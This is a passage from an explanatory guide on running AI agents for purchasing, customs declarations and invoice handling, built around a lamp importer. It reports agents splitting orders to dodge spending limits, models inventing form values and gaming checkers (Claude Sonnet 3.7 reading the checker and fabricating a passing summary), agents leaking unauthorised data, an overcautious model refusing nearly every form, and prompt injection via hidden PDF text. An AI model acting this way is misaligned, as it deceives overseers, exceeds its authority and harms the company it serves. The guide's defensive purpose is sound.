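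The seven-day rule catches the split. When Tuesday's order arrives, the gateway adds it to Monday's, gets $100,000 and sends the second order to the head of purchasing, but Monday's order has already gone. If the agent can see the manager's whole request, it should report it before sending either half. The rule also stops some legitimate orders, such as two unrelated $35,000 orders in the same week, and it misses a split spread over nine days, which the monthly limit protects against.

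An agent could also split an order unprompted, because two small orders would complete the task when one large order would not. This is a reason to keep the rule in the gateway, which can block split orders whatever the motive.

#### A discount with a commitment

The supplier then offers the lamps at $24 each if the importer agrees to buy 2,000 a month for a year. The first order would cost $48,000, well within the limit, but the agreement would commit the importer to spending $576,000.

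The mandate forbids minimum purchases, but a program can't easily recognise one in a supplier's contract. It may appear as a "volume commitment" or within the definition of a discount. A language model can look for it but may miss it. The requirement to use the importer's own form is more reliable, because the gateway only has to compare the text with the standard version. A supplier's document fails that comparison whatever its clauses mean, and a person then reads it.

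### Proving authority to a supplier

A company can restrict what its agent may do without the supplier knowing about the restriction. South and colleagues criticise this common arrangement as one-sided and propose signed credentials that the agent can show to outsiders.

The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards that people use when they let one website read their data on another. The user logs in to an identity provider, registers the agent there, and then signs a "delegation token", a digital file that authorises the agent to do certain things. The token refers to two others, one identifying the user and one describing the agent. It can also include limits, an expiry date and an address where others can check whether the user has withdrawn it.

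A supplier can check the tokens to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which user the agent acts for and what that user has permitted. If the supplier also uses an AI agent, the importer needs the same proof, because a fraudster's agent could otherwise pose as the supplier and collect the payment.

The token's legal value may be greater than its technical value. If it shows a $60,000 limit, the supplier can hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent had authority to spend $500,000. But a supplier that can read the limit also learns how much the importer is willing to spend. South and colleagues discuss an alternative, based on a web standard for verifiable credentials, that lets the holder reveal only what a particular deal requires. The importer might prove that an order is within its limit without revealing the limit.

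The token doesn't prove that the person who signed it had the right to commit the company. A warehouse clerk could sign a valid token for an agent the clerk wasn't authorized to set up. The token also doesn't show that the order is wise or free of prompt injection, since an agent following a hidden instruction presents the same token. The supplier can't check the monthly limit from its own records if the agent also buys from other suppliers.

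Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in September 2025, applies signed mandates to payments. If the buyer is present, the buyer signs a "cart mandate" that fixes the goods and the price. If the agent will buy later on its own, the buyer signs an "intent mandate" in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price. A separate payment mandate shows the card network or bank that an AI agent took part. These records are good evidence that somebody approved a purchase or its conditions. They are much weaker evidence of the other contract terms, such as who pays if the lamps arrive broken. Like the delegation token, they also depend on the signer's authority within the company.

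Blycha and colleagues propose going further with their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), published in November 2026. Companies would register their AI agents as "legal objects", each tied to at least one identified legal person. Machine-readable legal documents would govern each agent, and software would evaluate those documents each time the agent acts, taking account of the law then in force. They argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility or whether anyone validly granted the authority.

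A registry could answer the first question quickly, which would help a supplier that receives an order from an unfamiliar agent. The second is harder because a registry entry is only as reliable as the checks behind it, and a court could still find that the person who registered the agent had no power to do so. AULA is also a proposal, and Blycha and colleagues list its legislative basis and empirical validation among the open questions. For an ordinary purchase, existing rules already point to the company that used the agent, although Blycha and colleagues describe a "legal attribution gap" that threatens whole economies. A framework contract like the one in the last section would give the importer and a regular supplier most of the registry's benefit.

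### Withdrawing authority

A mandate also needs a way to end early. With a delegation token, the importer marks the token as revoked at the address it contains, and a supplier that checks there will refuse the next order. But a supplier that checks at 9:55 and relies on the result all day will miss a revocation at 10:00. Short expiry times reduce this risk by limiting how long a supplier can accept a revoked token. The payment mandates also have expiry times, and the buyer's bank can block the card. AULA includes what Blycha and colleagues call a "legal kill switch", which would end the agent's authority itself.

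Revoking the agent's authority doesn't cancel orders that a supplier has already accepted, and new orders may still bind the importer. Under agency law, apparent authority can outlast actual authority, because a supplier that has heard nothing may reasonably assume that the agent is still authorized. The importer should therefore block the agent at the gateway first, then revoke the token and tell its suppliers. It should also ask them for a list of open orders, in case any the agent placed are missing from its own records.

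### What developers tell their models

The companies that build the models also give them general instructions about scope and irreversible acts. These matter most where the mandate is silent.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the revision, explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) already told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate.

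According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. The importer should therefore put its limits in the developer's instructions, because the sales manager who wants 4,000 lamps may be able to change limits that are only in a chat message.

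*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new spec with the old one. Under a new note, models must not get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action, which applies well to the split order. Models must also treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. That would help if a developer testing the lamp agent had accidentally connected it to the supplier's live ordering system.

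OpenAI also moved the principle about controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level, which only OpenAI can change, to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though it may make little practical difference, given what users could already do. The move gives a company with many users another reason to set the rule at the developer's level. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The changed bank details are one of the easy cases, but the discount with a year's commitment is harder because a user might well want the lower price.

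Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. The January 2026 version says that a good professional stays within the scope of what they have been asked and authorised to do, and responsibly handles the tools and access entrusted to them. It notes that waiting for a person can delay long tasks, and suggests making choices clear and reversible so that work can continue. But it advises special caution before potentially destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. An agent following this approach might finish the paperwork for the $100,000 order and ask only before sending it.

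Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, has the strictest rules. It ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail the task rather than work around the rules. This requirement suits an agent with a spending limit. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training at the time.

None of these documents contains the importer's $60,000 limit, and a developer's published aims don't guarantee what its models do. Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The gateway has to block a forbidden order even if the model was supposed not to place it.

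Cornelißen explains that, under the latest Model Spec, a model shouldn't treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so. For approvals, this means that if the head of purchasing approves the $100,000 order in January, the agent has permission for that order only. The gateway should record the approval against the order's number and leave the $60,000 limit unchanged.

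## Fill in fields that are ambiguous or have no truthful answer

The gateway can block an order that is too large, but it can't check whether the lamps came from the country in the origin field. When such an entry is false, it is often partly because the form has no room for the true answer or because a field has more than one sensible reading.

### How a schema can mislead

Suppose the supplier's invoice leaves out the country of origin, and the importer's customs software requires a choice from a fixed list of countries with no "unknown" option. Whichever country the agent picks, it will be declaring an origin it has no evidence for.

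Software that enforces the schema while the model writes can turn a weak guess into a confident entry. It removes every forbidden answer and scales up the rest until their probabilities total 100%. Suppose the model had a 90% chance of writing "unknown", 8% for "China" and 2% for "Vietnam". Without "unknown" on the list, China rises to 80% and Vietnam to 20%. The finished form will probably contain "China", with no sign that the model favoured "unknown". Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proved in *Constrained Decoding* that enforcement can't lower accuracy if the correct answer satisfies the schema and the prompt and reasoning stay the same, because scaling up can only make that answer more likely. The proof doesn't cover a schema that excludes the correct answer, here "unknown".

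If the freight box on the invoice is empty, the supplier may have charged nothing, included freight in the price or forgotten to fill it in. An agent that enters "0" on the customs form is claiming that there was no charge, which is only one of those possibilities. Zero is a reasonable entry if the contract lists every charge the supplier may make and freight isn't among them. If the list covers only some charges, the freight charge is unknown.

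*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether models follow stated rules about missing information, using the same scenarios under three rules: missing information means "unknown", it means "false", or it means "false" only for some of the records. Some agents answered "unknown" even though the prompt told them to treat missing information as false. A model can therefore overuse an escape value such as "unknown" as well as ignore it, so the field's description should explain what a blank in each source means.

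Units and dates are ambiguous when the schema doesn't define them. A quantity of 200 could mean 200 lamps or 200 cartons of ten. "03/04/2027" is March 4 to an American importer and April 3 to most European suppliers, which matters if a tariff changes on April 1. Naming the fields "quantity_lamps" and "date_yyyy_mm_dd" makes clear what the importer wants entered, but the agent still has to find out which units and date format the supplier used.

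A field's name can also suggest the opposite of its effect. ERPNext, an open-source program for sales, stock and accounts, has a field called "so_required", where "so" stands for sales order. The current edition of ERPNext's *Selling Settings* describes a company-wide setting that requires a sales order before an invoice, and an exception a company can switch on for a particular customer. An older edition labels the customer's checkbox "Allow Sales Invoice Creation Without Sales Order", and the data stores that checkbox as "so_required". A value of 1 on a customer's record therefore means that a sales order is not required.

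Suppose the importer resells its lamps to a chain of shops and tells the agent never to invoice the chain without a sales order. The agent finds "so_required" on the chain's record and sets it to 1. ERPNext accepts the change without an error, but despite the field's name, a value of 1 allows invoices without a sales order.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that came across this field while working through 207 ERPNext tasks. The agent could keep notes, and it recorded that "so_required=1" allows invoices without sales orders. Having notes raised its success rate by 5.3 percentage points and cut the cost per task by about a quarter, although this was one model going through the tasks once. The example shows that the field is misleading, but not how often agents misread it.

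An agent should read a field's label and documentation before changing it, then test the effect. Here, it could try to create an invoice without an order in a test copy of ERPNext and confirm that the program rejects it. If the builder controls the tool, they can remove the ambiguity by giving the field a clearer name, such as "allow_invoice_without_order".

The names and layout of tools can affect an agent's success even when nothing about them is misleading. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote sets of tools in up to 32 ways without changing what the tools could do. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the version. Merging all the functions in a subject area into one tool lowered success by a median of 19 percentage points across nine models whose weights anyone can download. The importer would therefore probably do better with separate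 tools for orders, invoices and customs entries than with one tool and a "document type" field. No version was best for every model, so the builder should test the real form with the model that will fill it in.

### What PhantomFill found

In PhantomFill, published in July 2026, Usman kept the input and the question the same and had models answer in one of three formats:

- two to four sentences of prose
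- a form in which every field allows an escape value, either "insufficient evidence" or null
- a form with required fields and no escape value

The inputs don't contain the answers to the questions. In one set, the model gets social media posts with counts such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no text from any reply, and has to describe what people think. In the other, it gets support tickets with details such as the length of the call, but no transcript, and has to give the customer's mood, main complaints and a representative quote. Any specific answer is invented, so a program can score the forms without judging whether an answer is plausible. A language model scored the prose responses.

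For the social media posts, the thirteen models invented answers at these rates:

| Model | Prose | Form with escape value | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

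GPT-5.5 is the clearest evidence that a form can cause a model to invent answers, because in prose it nearly always answered that it had no replies to go on. The 100% result for the open-weight models is less striking than it looks, because most of them were already inventing answers in prose, and the form eliminated the few honest answers they gave.

In the support tickets, the most dangerous fields were required ones that accepted only fixed choices. When the fields were required, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 tickets, typically inferring "frustrated" from a high priority and three earlier contacts. It never invented a quote, because it could write "no quote available" in the text box. On the lamp declaration, the country of origin needs more protection than the description of the goods because, like the mood, it must be chosen from a fixed list.

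None of the Claude models invented anything for the tickets, not even Sonnet, which had made up the public's views in 90% of its forms about posts. When Usman supplied the transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't refusing everything. A model's good record on one kind of form doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another, including customs forms.

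#### Escape values

Adding an escape value solved the problem for GPT-5.5 and nearly solved it for Opus, but it did little for Sonnet or most of the open-weight models. Usman slightly overstates this in the abstract by writing that all nine open-weight models ignored the option, because Gemma 4 26B used it 40% of the time.

Usman also ran five small open-weight models with software that forced their output to fit the form, so they couldn't refuse in prose. Every field accepted "insufficient evidence" or null. In about 200 trials, none of the models used either value for the mood, the themes or the sample reaction. They did so 12 times for the level of controversy, after inventing everything else. Usman interprets this as the models avoiding the option wherever using it would have meant giving up an answer.

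#### Instructions and refusals

Telling a model not to guess worked much better in prose than in forms. In an earlier version of the task, an instruction not to infer people's mood cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the instruction made no difference for four of the six models Usman tried, including GPT-5.5. It stopped Phi-4, which returned only nulls, and Opus mostly refused with or without it. Usman ran only ten trials per model here, but the failures were complete enough to take seriously. A company that tests its instructions in a chat window and then connects the model to a form may lose their benefit without noticing.

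Some models avoided inventing an answer by refusing to fill in the form. Haiku wrote a prose explanation in all 40 trials on posts, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. These were the honest responses, but software that expects a completed form treats prose as an error. If a developer fixes the error by enforcing the format, the model can no longer refuse. On the tickets, Opus returned a more useful response, a small data record with the status "insufficient data" and a reason. Software can read that record and send the problem to a person.

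Usman, the sole author of PhantomFill, wrote the experiment's inputs and included no invoices, contracts or customs forms. The leading models it tested also have newer versions, and better training could have changed their behaviour. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent would invent the lamps' country of origin. The experiment is more useful as a template. The importer can remove the country of origin from twenty old invoices, give them to its agent and count how many come back with a country filled in.

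### Lists with a minimum length

Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, tested a related problem on 558 real documents, including emails and receipts. They asked eight open-weight models for lists, such as all the requests in an email, and sometimes required more entries than the document contained. Without a minimum, 34.5% of the lists were too long. This rose to 55.4% when the schema set a minimum of three or five, and to 90.1% when software enforced the minimum.

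Most of the extra entries were real text from the wrong part of the document. One email contained a single request, and a model that had to find three requests added another sentence from the email and "Thanks, Alan". The equivalent error on a lamp invoice would be listing the freight charge as a second product. Automatically checking that each entry appears in the source wouldn't catch this error, and about half of the extra entries passed such a check.

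Allowing "N/A" under an enforced minimum reduced the share of padded lists only from 90.1% to 51.0%. It worked much better when the document contained no true items and the minimum was one, which matters because minimums above one are rare in published schemas. In that test, models listed something in 82.4% of cases when the minimum was enforced, but in only 30.0% when "N/A" was also allowed, slightly below the rate with no minimum. Telling models that a shorter list was fine also removed the average effect of the minimum, but they then missed more true items.

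When a form fails validation, many software libraries automatically send the error back to the model and ask it to try again. This was the worst remedy Barali and Paudel tested. When they used it on lists that failed for being too short, the share with too many entries rose from 10.0% to 69.0% for one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Many of the short lists had been correct. An agent that receives "country of origin missing" from the customs software shouldn't be asked to try again until something passes.

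### When the agent picks the convenient answer

The form's design alone can produce false entries, and the company can make them more likely by how it judges the agent. If it judges the agent by how many declarations the customs system accepts, the agent does better by entering any valid country than by truthfully leaving the field blank. If it judges the agent by how little duty the importer pays, the agent has a reason to choose the valid country with the lowest duty.

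Researchers call it specification gaming when an action scores well on a test but the people who set the test didn't want that action. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) looked for it in eight settings, two of which resemble office paperwork.

In the data-entry test, a model had to complete several tasks and save the answers in one file, but the instructions for one task were missing. The model knew that a program would check only that every task had an answer in roughly the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the article it had to summarise was missing, read the checking program and invented a summary that would pass. In the sales test, a model had to record the quarter's sales, but the valid sales fell short of its quota. It could reach the quota by recording a colleague's sale as its own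 or accepting too large a discount.

Simple instructions helped in both tests. When the researchers told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate of invented answers in the data-entry test fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. A direct instruction not to log invalid sales brought cheating in the sales test close to zero. These results are more encouraging than PhantomFill's, possibly because the models were free to leave an entry out. But the instructions named the exact misconduct the researchers were looking for, and the researchers warn that a company wouldn't know every possible trick in advance.

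The data-entry test carries over fairly well to a customs system that checks only whether a field is complete. It is weaker evidence about choices that affect duty, because none of the eight settings let a model save money by choosing among plausible codes. The models are also old by now, but a more capable model isn't necessarily safer here. In four pairs of open-weight models, the version with additional reinforcement learning for reasoning (training that rewards successful answers) gamed its task between 32% and 170% more often.

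Customs forms can give importers a strong incentive to guess. US tariffs on some products containing aluminium depend on where the metal was smelted and cast, which can differ from the product's country of origin. According to AACB's *CBP Updates Section 232 Aluminum Reporting Guidance* (2025), a notice on a customs trade site, importers previously had to enter a country code even if they didn't know the right one. CBP's *Section 232 Aluminum Import Instructions for Reporting Unknown* (2025) introduced the entry "UN", for unknown, from June 28, 2025. Importers who used it had to pay the 200% duty that applied to Russian aluminium.

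That rate is meant to stop importers of Russian aluminium from avoiding the duty by claiming not to know the source. But it also makes "unknown" an expensive entry for an honest importer with poor records. If the rule covers $4,000 of aluminium in the lamps, truthfully entering "UN" costs $8,000 in duty, while a guess at almost any other country costs less and passes the same format check. The importer should therefore never reward its agent for lowering the duty through this field, and should ask the supplier for the metal's history before placing the order.

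### When the form asks for too much

The owner of a form can also benefit from a gap. Suppose the lamp supplier's order portal requires the importer's expected resale price. The supplier doesn't need that price to ship lamps, but knowing it would help in the next negotiation. The head of purchasing didn't give the agent the price, but the agent can open the price list on the company's shared drive.

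*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested this situation with consumer forms for job applications, returns, travel bookings and medical intake. The agent received a summary containing everything it needed except one requested item. It could also access more sensitive records that the user hadn't authorised it to use. The website described extra information as helpful, for instance because it might reduce follow-up questions. The site contained no hidden instructions, so defences against prompt injection would have had nothing to block.

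Cheong and colleagues report an average unauthorised disclosure of about 37% across three agent programs and models from three companies. The figure averages two scores for completed tasks, so it isn't the share of runs that leaked something. One score measures how much of the user's own information the agent disclosed and how sensitive it was, and the other measures the share of other people's details it disclosed. The agents often opened order histories or insurance records to find the missing item, then submitted other information they had seen there.

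When the missing item was an email address, three of the models made one up in every run instead of searching for it. Cheong and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on the type of field, since an email address is easy to guess and an insurance number isn't. A country of origin is also very easy to guess, so agents may make that up too.

Telling the agents which sources and fields they could use reduced disclosure but also lowered the share of tasks they completed, to about 30%. Having a second model check the form just before submission worked better. It compared the form with the approved summary and cleared any optional field the summary didn't support. In tests with three models, this removed over 96% of the disclosure without reducing completed tasks.

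The check never clears required fields, so it wouldn't stop an agent from disclosing private details in a required text box, as GPT-5.4 sometimes did, or from entering an invented email address in a required field. The supplier could defeat the check by marking the resale price as required. The importer needs to keep the agent from accessing the price list during purchasing and have it report any required field that the approved sources can't fill. The supplier may well accept the order without that information.

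### A working record for the country of origin

The remedy for all these problems is to separate what the agent knows from what the official form accepts. The agent first fills in a working record that belongs to the importer. Every field in it has a value, a source and a status, and "unknown" is always a permitted status. A separate program then copies entries to the official form only when their status allows it.

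For the lamps, suppose the supplier's invoice gives Vietnam as the country of origin, while page 12 of the technical file names a factory in China. The agent's record might look like this:

```json
{
  "field": "country_of_origin",
  "evidence": [
    {"value": "VN", "source": "supplier invoice, line 1"},
    {"value": "CN", "source": "technical file, page 12"}
  ],
  "status": "conflicting",
  "value": null,
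  "question": "What work did each factory do on the lamps?",
  "ask": "supplier",
  "blocks": "customs entry"
}
```

The evidence comes before the value because a model writes from top to bottom, and it might otherwise choose a country first and then look for support. The copying program follows fixed rules:

| Status | Meaning | What goes on the official form |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A source supports the value, and a person or a fixed rule has accepted it | The value |
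| Estimated | The importer has a sound basis but no exact figure | The value with the official mark for estimates, if the form allows one |
| Not applicable | The field doesn't concern these goods | The form's own entry for that case |
| Unknown | The importer has looked and found no answer | The form's own "unknown", if it has one |
| Conflicting | The sources disagree | Nothing |

If the official form has no suitable entry, the copying program holds the whole document. For example, the origin field in the importer's software accepts only countries, so the program can't enter "unknown" or "conflicting" there. The model can't bypass the hold by filling in the form itself, because only the copying program has access to it.

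The agent asks the supplier, which replies that the Chinese factory made the lamps and the Vietnamese one only packed them. For ordinary US customs purposes, packing goods doesn't usually change their country of origin. The importer's customs broker therefore sets the value to "CN" and the status to "confirmed", and the program copies the value to the entry. The record keeps the invoice's "VN" and the supplier's reply, so anyone can later see why the declaration differs from the invoice. The importer should also ask the supplier to correct the invoice, because customs receives it too.

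The agent shouldn't be able to mark its own answer as confirmed in a field that affects duty or tax. A program that checks whether "VN" appears in the invoice would catch a country the model had made up, but not one taken from the wrong place, such as the supplier's address, which is the kind of error Barali and Paudel often found. A fixed rule can confirm simple fields, such as an invoice number that matches in two documents.

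Training can also help. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes an agent trained partly on forms that required an answer the user hadn't given, with a simulated user who supplied the missing details on request. Too much caution is also a failure. An earlier model, Fara-7B, refused nearly every form, even when the user had provided all the information and permission to submit.

Using a working record takes time. If the lamps are already in port, the importer may have to pay for storage while the supplier looks for an answer, and the sales manager will want the agent to enter something. The best way to reduce this pressure is to create the record and ask for the origin when the importer places the order, weeks before the ship arrives. The experiments support parts of this design, especially the escape values and the check before submission, but none tested the whole record on customs forms. The importer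 should first test the record on old shipments and compare the results with what its broker filed.

### When two readings are defensible

A field can be ambiguous even when the facts are clear. Suppose the Vietnamese factory actually assembles the lamps, using light modules and drivers from China. The importer could argue that the lamps are Vietnamese because they were assembled there, or that they are Chinese because the Chinese parts give them their essential character. More evidence from the supplier may not settle the question, because the dispute is about what "country of origin" means.

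When a field is ambiguous, the agent should start with the official guidance for it, such as the form's instructions, the regulation that defines the term and published rulings on similar goods. If the guidance favours one reading, the agent should use that reading, whether it raises or lowers the duty. For a supplier's form, the agent should start with the supplier's instructions, and it can ask the supplier what a box means.

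If the guidance allows both readings, the agent should note each in the working record with its reasons and the difference in duty, and a person should choose. The record should also include the date and the guidance consulted, so that the importer can treat the next shipment the same way. An importer that declares identical lamps as Vietnamese in March and Chinese in April, depending on the tariff, will have trouble defending either declaration. The same approach works for tariff codes, where two plausible codes can carry different rates.

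The importer may choose the reading with the lower duty if the guidance supports it, but the lower duty can't be the only reason. One safeguard is to hide the duty rates from the agent until it has written down which reading the guidance supports. Another is to swap the rates in a test and run the comparison again. If the agent's preferred country changes with the rates, it was choosing by duty.

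## Check, issue and pay invoices

The supplier's invoice for the lamps should be easier to check than the country of origin on a customs form, because the importer already knows what it ordered and at what price. The agent can compare nearly every entry with the order, the delivery record or the importer's file on the supplier. It makes a mistake when it copies details from the invoice that it could have looked up elsewhere.

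### What an invoice does in law

An invoice is evidence of a debt that the contract creates, so a wrong price on the invoice doesn't change what the importer owes. But under a doctrine called "account stated", US courts can treat a buyer as having agreed to the amount if it keeps the invoice for a long time without objecting. An agent that finds a wrong price should therefore get an objection sent promptly, since leaving the invoice unpaid doesn't count as objecting.

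VAT creates a risk for the company that issues an invoice. The EU's main VAT law is the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2006/112/EC* (2006). Article 203, in *Obligations of Taxable Persons and Certain Non-Taxable Persons*, makes VAT "payable by any person who enters the VAT on an invoice". The European Commission lists this among the exceptions to the basic rule that a supplier pays VAT on its taxable sales. VATupdate (2025) explains that the issuer owes the tax even if the sale was not subject to VAT, because the buyer might otherwise use the invoice to reclaim VAT that nobody had paid.

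Suppose the lamp importer has a German subsidiary that sells €10,000 of lamps to a VAT-registered shop in France and ships them there. Germany normally charges no VAT on such a sale, and the shop accounts for the tax in France. If the subsidiary's agent adds German VAT at 19%, the subsidiary owes Germany €1,900 until it corrects the invoice. The shop generally can't deduct that €1,900, because no German VAT was due on the sale.

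The EU Court of Justice limited the rule in 2022, in a case about an Austrian indoor playground that had charged its customers 20% VAT instead of the correct 13%. The customers were consumers who couldn't deduct the tax, so the invoices put no public revenue at risk and Article 203 didn't apply.

In a 2024 case closer to that of a company with an AI agent, an employee of a Polish company had issued false invoices in its name without its knowledge. The court held that the employee owed the VAT unless the company had failed to take reasonable care in supervising them. An AI agent can't owe tax, so if one did the same, there would be nobody to owe the VAT in the company's place. The company would probably have to argue about how well it had supervised the software.

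The subsidiary should therefore let a fixed program choose the VAT treatment based on the two countries, the customer's VAT number and the type of goods. The model can draft the rest of the invoice. The program should also assign the invoice number only when the subsidiary issues the invoice, so that abandoned drafts leave no gaps in the sequence. Once the customer has the invoice, the subsidiary has to correct any errors formally, usually with a credit note, rather than just replace the file.

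### Structured invoices

A structured invoice is a data file in which every figure has a labelled field, so software doesn't have to work out which number is the total, as it does with an emailed PDF. In the EU, the standard EN 16931 defines what such a file can contain, including the seller's VAT number, the price of each item and the amount due.

Peppol is a network for sending these files. The supplier's software passes the invoice to a service provider, called an access point. The access point looks up the buyer's Peppol address and sends the file to the buyer's access point, which delivers it to the buyer's software.

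Several European countries now require structured invoices for sales between businesses within the country:

| Country | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Belgium | Since January 1, 2026, businesses must exchange structured invoices, normally over Peppol |
| Poland | Businesses must issue invoices through a state system called KSeF, the largest from February 1, 2026 and most others from April 1 |
| France | From September 1, 2026, all businesses must be able to receive structured invoices, and large and mid-sized ones must issue them. Smaller ones follow in September 2027 |
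| Germany | Businesses have had to be able to receive them since 2025. The duty to issue them applies to larger businesses from 2027 and to the rest from 2028 |

The EU will extend the requirement to sales between businesses in different member states in July 2030. The United States has no general mandate, so the lamp importer will keep receiving ordinary PDF invoices for years. Its agent needs to handle both kinds of invoice.

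In Poland, uploading an invoice to KSeF, the national e-invoicing system, can have immediate tax consequences. Once KSeF accepts the invoice, the seller has issued it and can't delete it, only correct it with another one. An agent therefore needs permission to submit before uploading anything to KSeF.

Before an invoice goes out, software usually validates it against the standard. Some of the rules check arithmetic, such as whether the net total plus VAT equals the gross total. An invoice for 2,000 lamps at $28 each, totalling $56,000, passes even if the contract price was $25, because the software doesn't compare the invoice with the contract. Similarly, the two check digits in an IBAN, the account number format that European banks use, catch most typing errors but not fraud, because a fraudster's IBAN has correct check digits too.

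Delivery over Peppol is also weak evidence that the importer owes anything. Access points are supposed to check who their customers are, which makes impersonating a supplier harder than by email, but a properly registered company can still send an invoice for lamps that nobody ordered.

### When the page and the data file disagree

A hybrid invoice, such as Factur-X (called ZUGFeRD in Germany), is a PDF with a structured data file embedded in it. A person reads the page and accounting software reads the file, but the format doesn't ensure that the two match.

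Suppose the lamp supplier sends a Factur-X invoice that shows $50,000 on the PDF page and $56,000 in the embedded XML. The finance director opens the PDF, sees the agreed price and approves the invoice. The payment software reads the XML and pays $56,000. The mismatch may be innocent. For example, the supplier's software may have taken the price on the page from the contract and the price in the XML from a new catalogue.

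If the page and the file show the same total but different bank accounts, the importer could lose the whole $50,000. Someone who intercepts the supplier's email can change the account in the file without changing the page, so a person who checks the page carefully will find nothing wrong.

In October 2024, Germany's finance ministry explained that the structured data in a hybrid invoice prevails over the readable page for VAT when the two differ. A page with different figures may count as a second invoice, and the supplier could then owe VAT on that too. The French system also takes its tax data from the structured file. For other countries, the importer should check the local rule.

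The importer still doesn't have to pay $56,000, because the contract sets the price. The German rule also doesn't guarantee that the bank account in the file is genuine. The agent should compare the file with the page and stop if they differ on the seller, the invoice number, the date, the currency, the total, the tax or the bank account. If it always followed the file, it would overpay in this case, but it would also lose money by following a page that someone had altered.

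The comparison should use an image of the page, because a PDF can contain text that a reader never sees. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) uses a similar method to find hidden commands to AI systems. It turns a suspicious passage into an image, runs text recognition on it and reports any words that are in the document's text but not visible on the page. It found the hidden command in all 26 test documents that Murray made using tricks such as white text and tiny type. Across a larger collection that included papers, CVs and theses, it raised a false alarm on roughly one document in a thousand.

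PhantomLint runs its comparison only on text that resembles a command, so a changed account number wouldn't trigger it. The importer's program needs to compare the chosen fields on every invoice. Text recognition will sometimes misread a digit and cause a false mismatch, but someone can resolve that in a few minutes.

### The checks before payment

The agent should first check who sent the invoice. It looks for the supplier's legal name, tax number and email domain or Peppol address in the importer's own supplier file, and ignores logos and letterheads, which anyone can copy. If the supplier isn't in the file, the agent stops and a person decides whether to add the supplier.

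Next, the agent compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record, which accountants call a three-way match. If the importer ordered 2,000 lamps at $25 each and the warehouse counted 1,960, the agent should propose paying $49,000 and ask the supplier about the other 40. If there is no delivery record, the agent should ask the warehouse for one rather than assume that the lamps arrived.

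Duplicate invoices are easy to miss because they are rarely identical. The same invoice may arrive by email as "INV-1043" and over Peppol as "1043". The agent should strip punctuation and prefixes before comparing invoice numbers, and look for earlier invoices from the same supplier with the same amount and order number.

The tax check depends on the deal. Exporting countries normally charge no VAT on goods that leave for the United States, so VAT on the lamp invoice is a reason to ask the supplier why it was charged. The German subsidiary has to check more, including the VAT rate and whether the seller's VAT number is valid, because the tax office may refuse a deduction for VAT that the seller shouldn't have charged.

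The agent then compares the bank account on the invoice with the one in the supplier file. If they differ, it stops, and a person calls a contact whose number was on file before the invoice arrived. Calling the number on the invoice or replying to the email could reach a fraudster instead of the supplier. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account for transfers in euros. This helps the German subsidiary, but it doesn't help against a fraudster who has opened an account under a similar name, and it doesn't cover the importer's dollar payments.

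A buyer that pays a fraudster instead of its supplier may still owe the supplier. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a US car dealer bought 20 vehicles from another dealer and sent about $736,000 to a fraudster who had got into the seller's email and supplied new payment instructions. The federal appeals court sent the case back for a trial on which dealer had been in the better position to prevent the loss. An importer that hadn't phoned its supplier to confirm new payment instructions would have a weak case in such a trial.

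After these checks, the invoice goes for approval. The approver should see the order, the delivery record and the account on file next to the invoice, with any differences marked. An approver who sees only the invoice can't check it against those records.

Payment comes last. A separate program, not the model, should write the payment instruction, taking the account from the supplier file and the amount from the matched records. It should also give each invoice one permanent payment reference. If the connection to the bank fails halfway through, the program can use the reference to check whether the first attempt went through. An agent that simply tries again may pay twice. Under the importer's mandate, a person still has to release the payment.

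### What happens when the invoice is hostile

Fraudsters sent false invoices to people long before AI agents existed. An agent adds a second danger, prompt injection.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against inserted commands on simulated tasks that included banking, shopping and travel. The usual test inserts the same handwritten command every time, but AutoDojo has a second model rewrite the command over six rounds, with each version's success rate as its only feedback.

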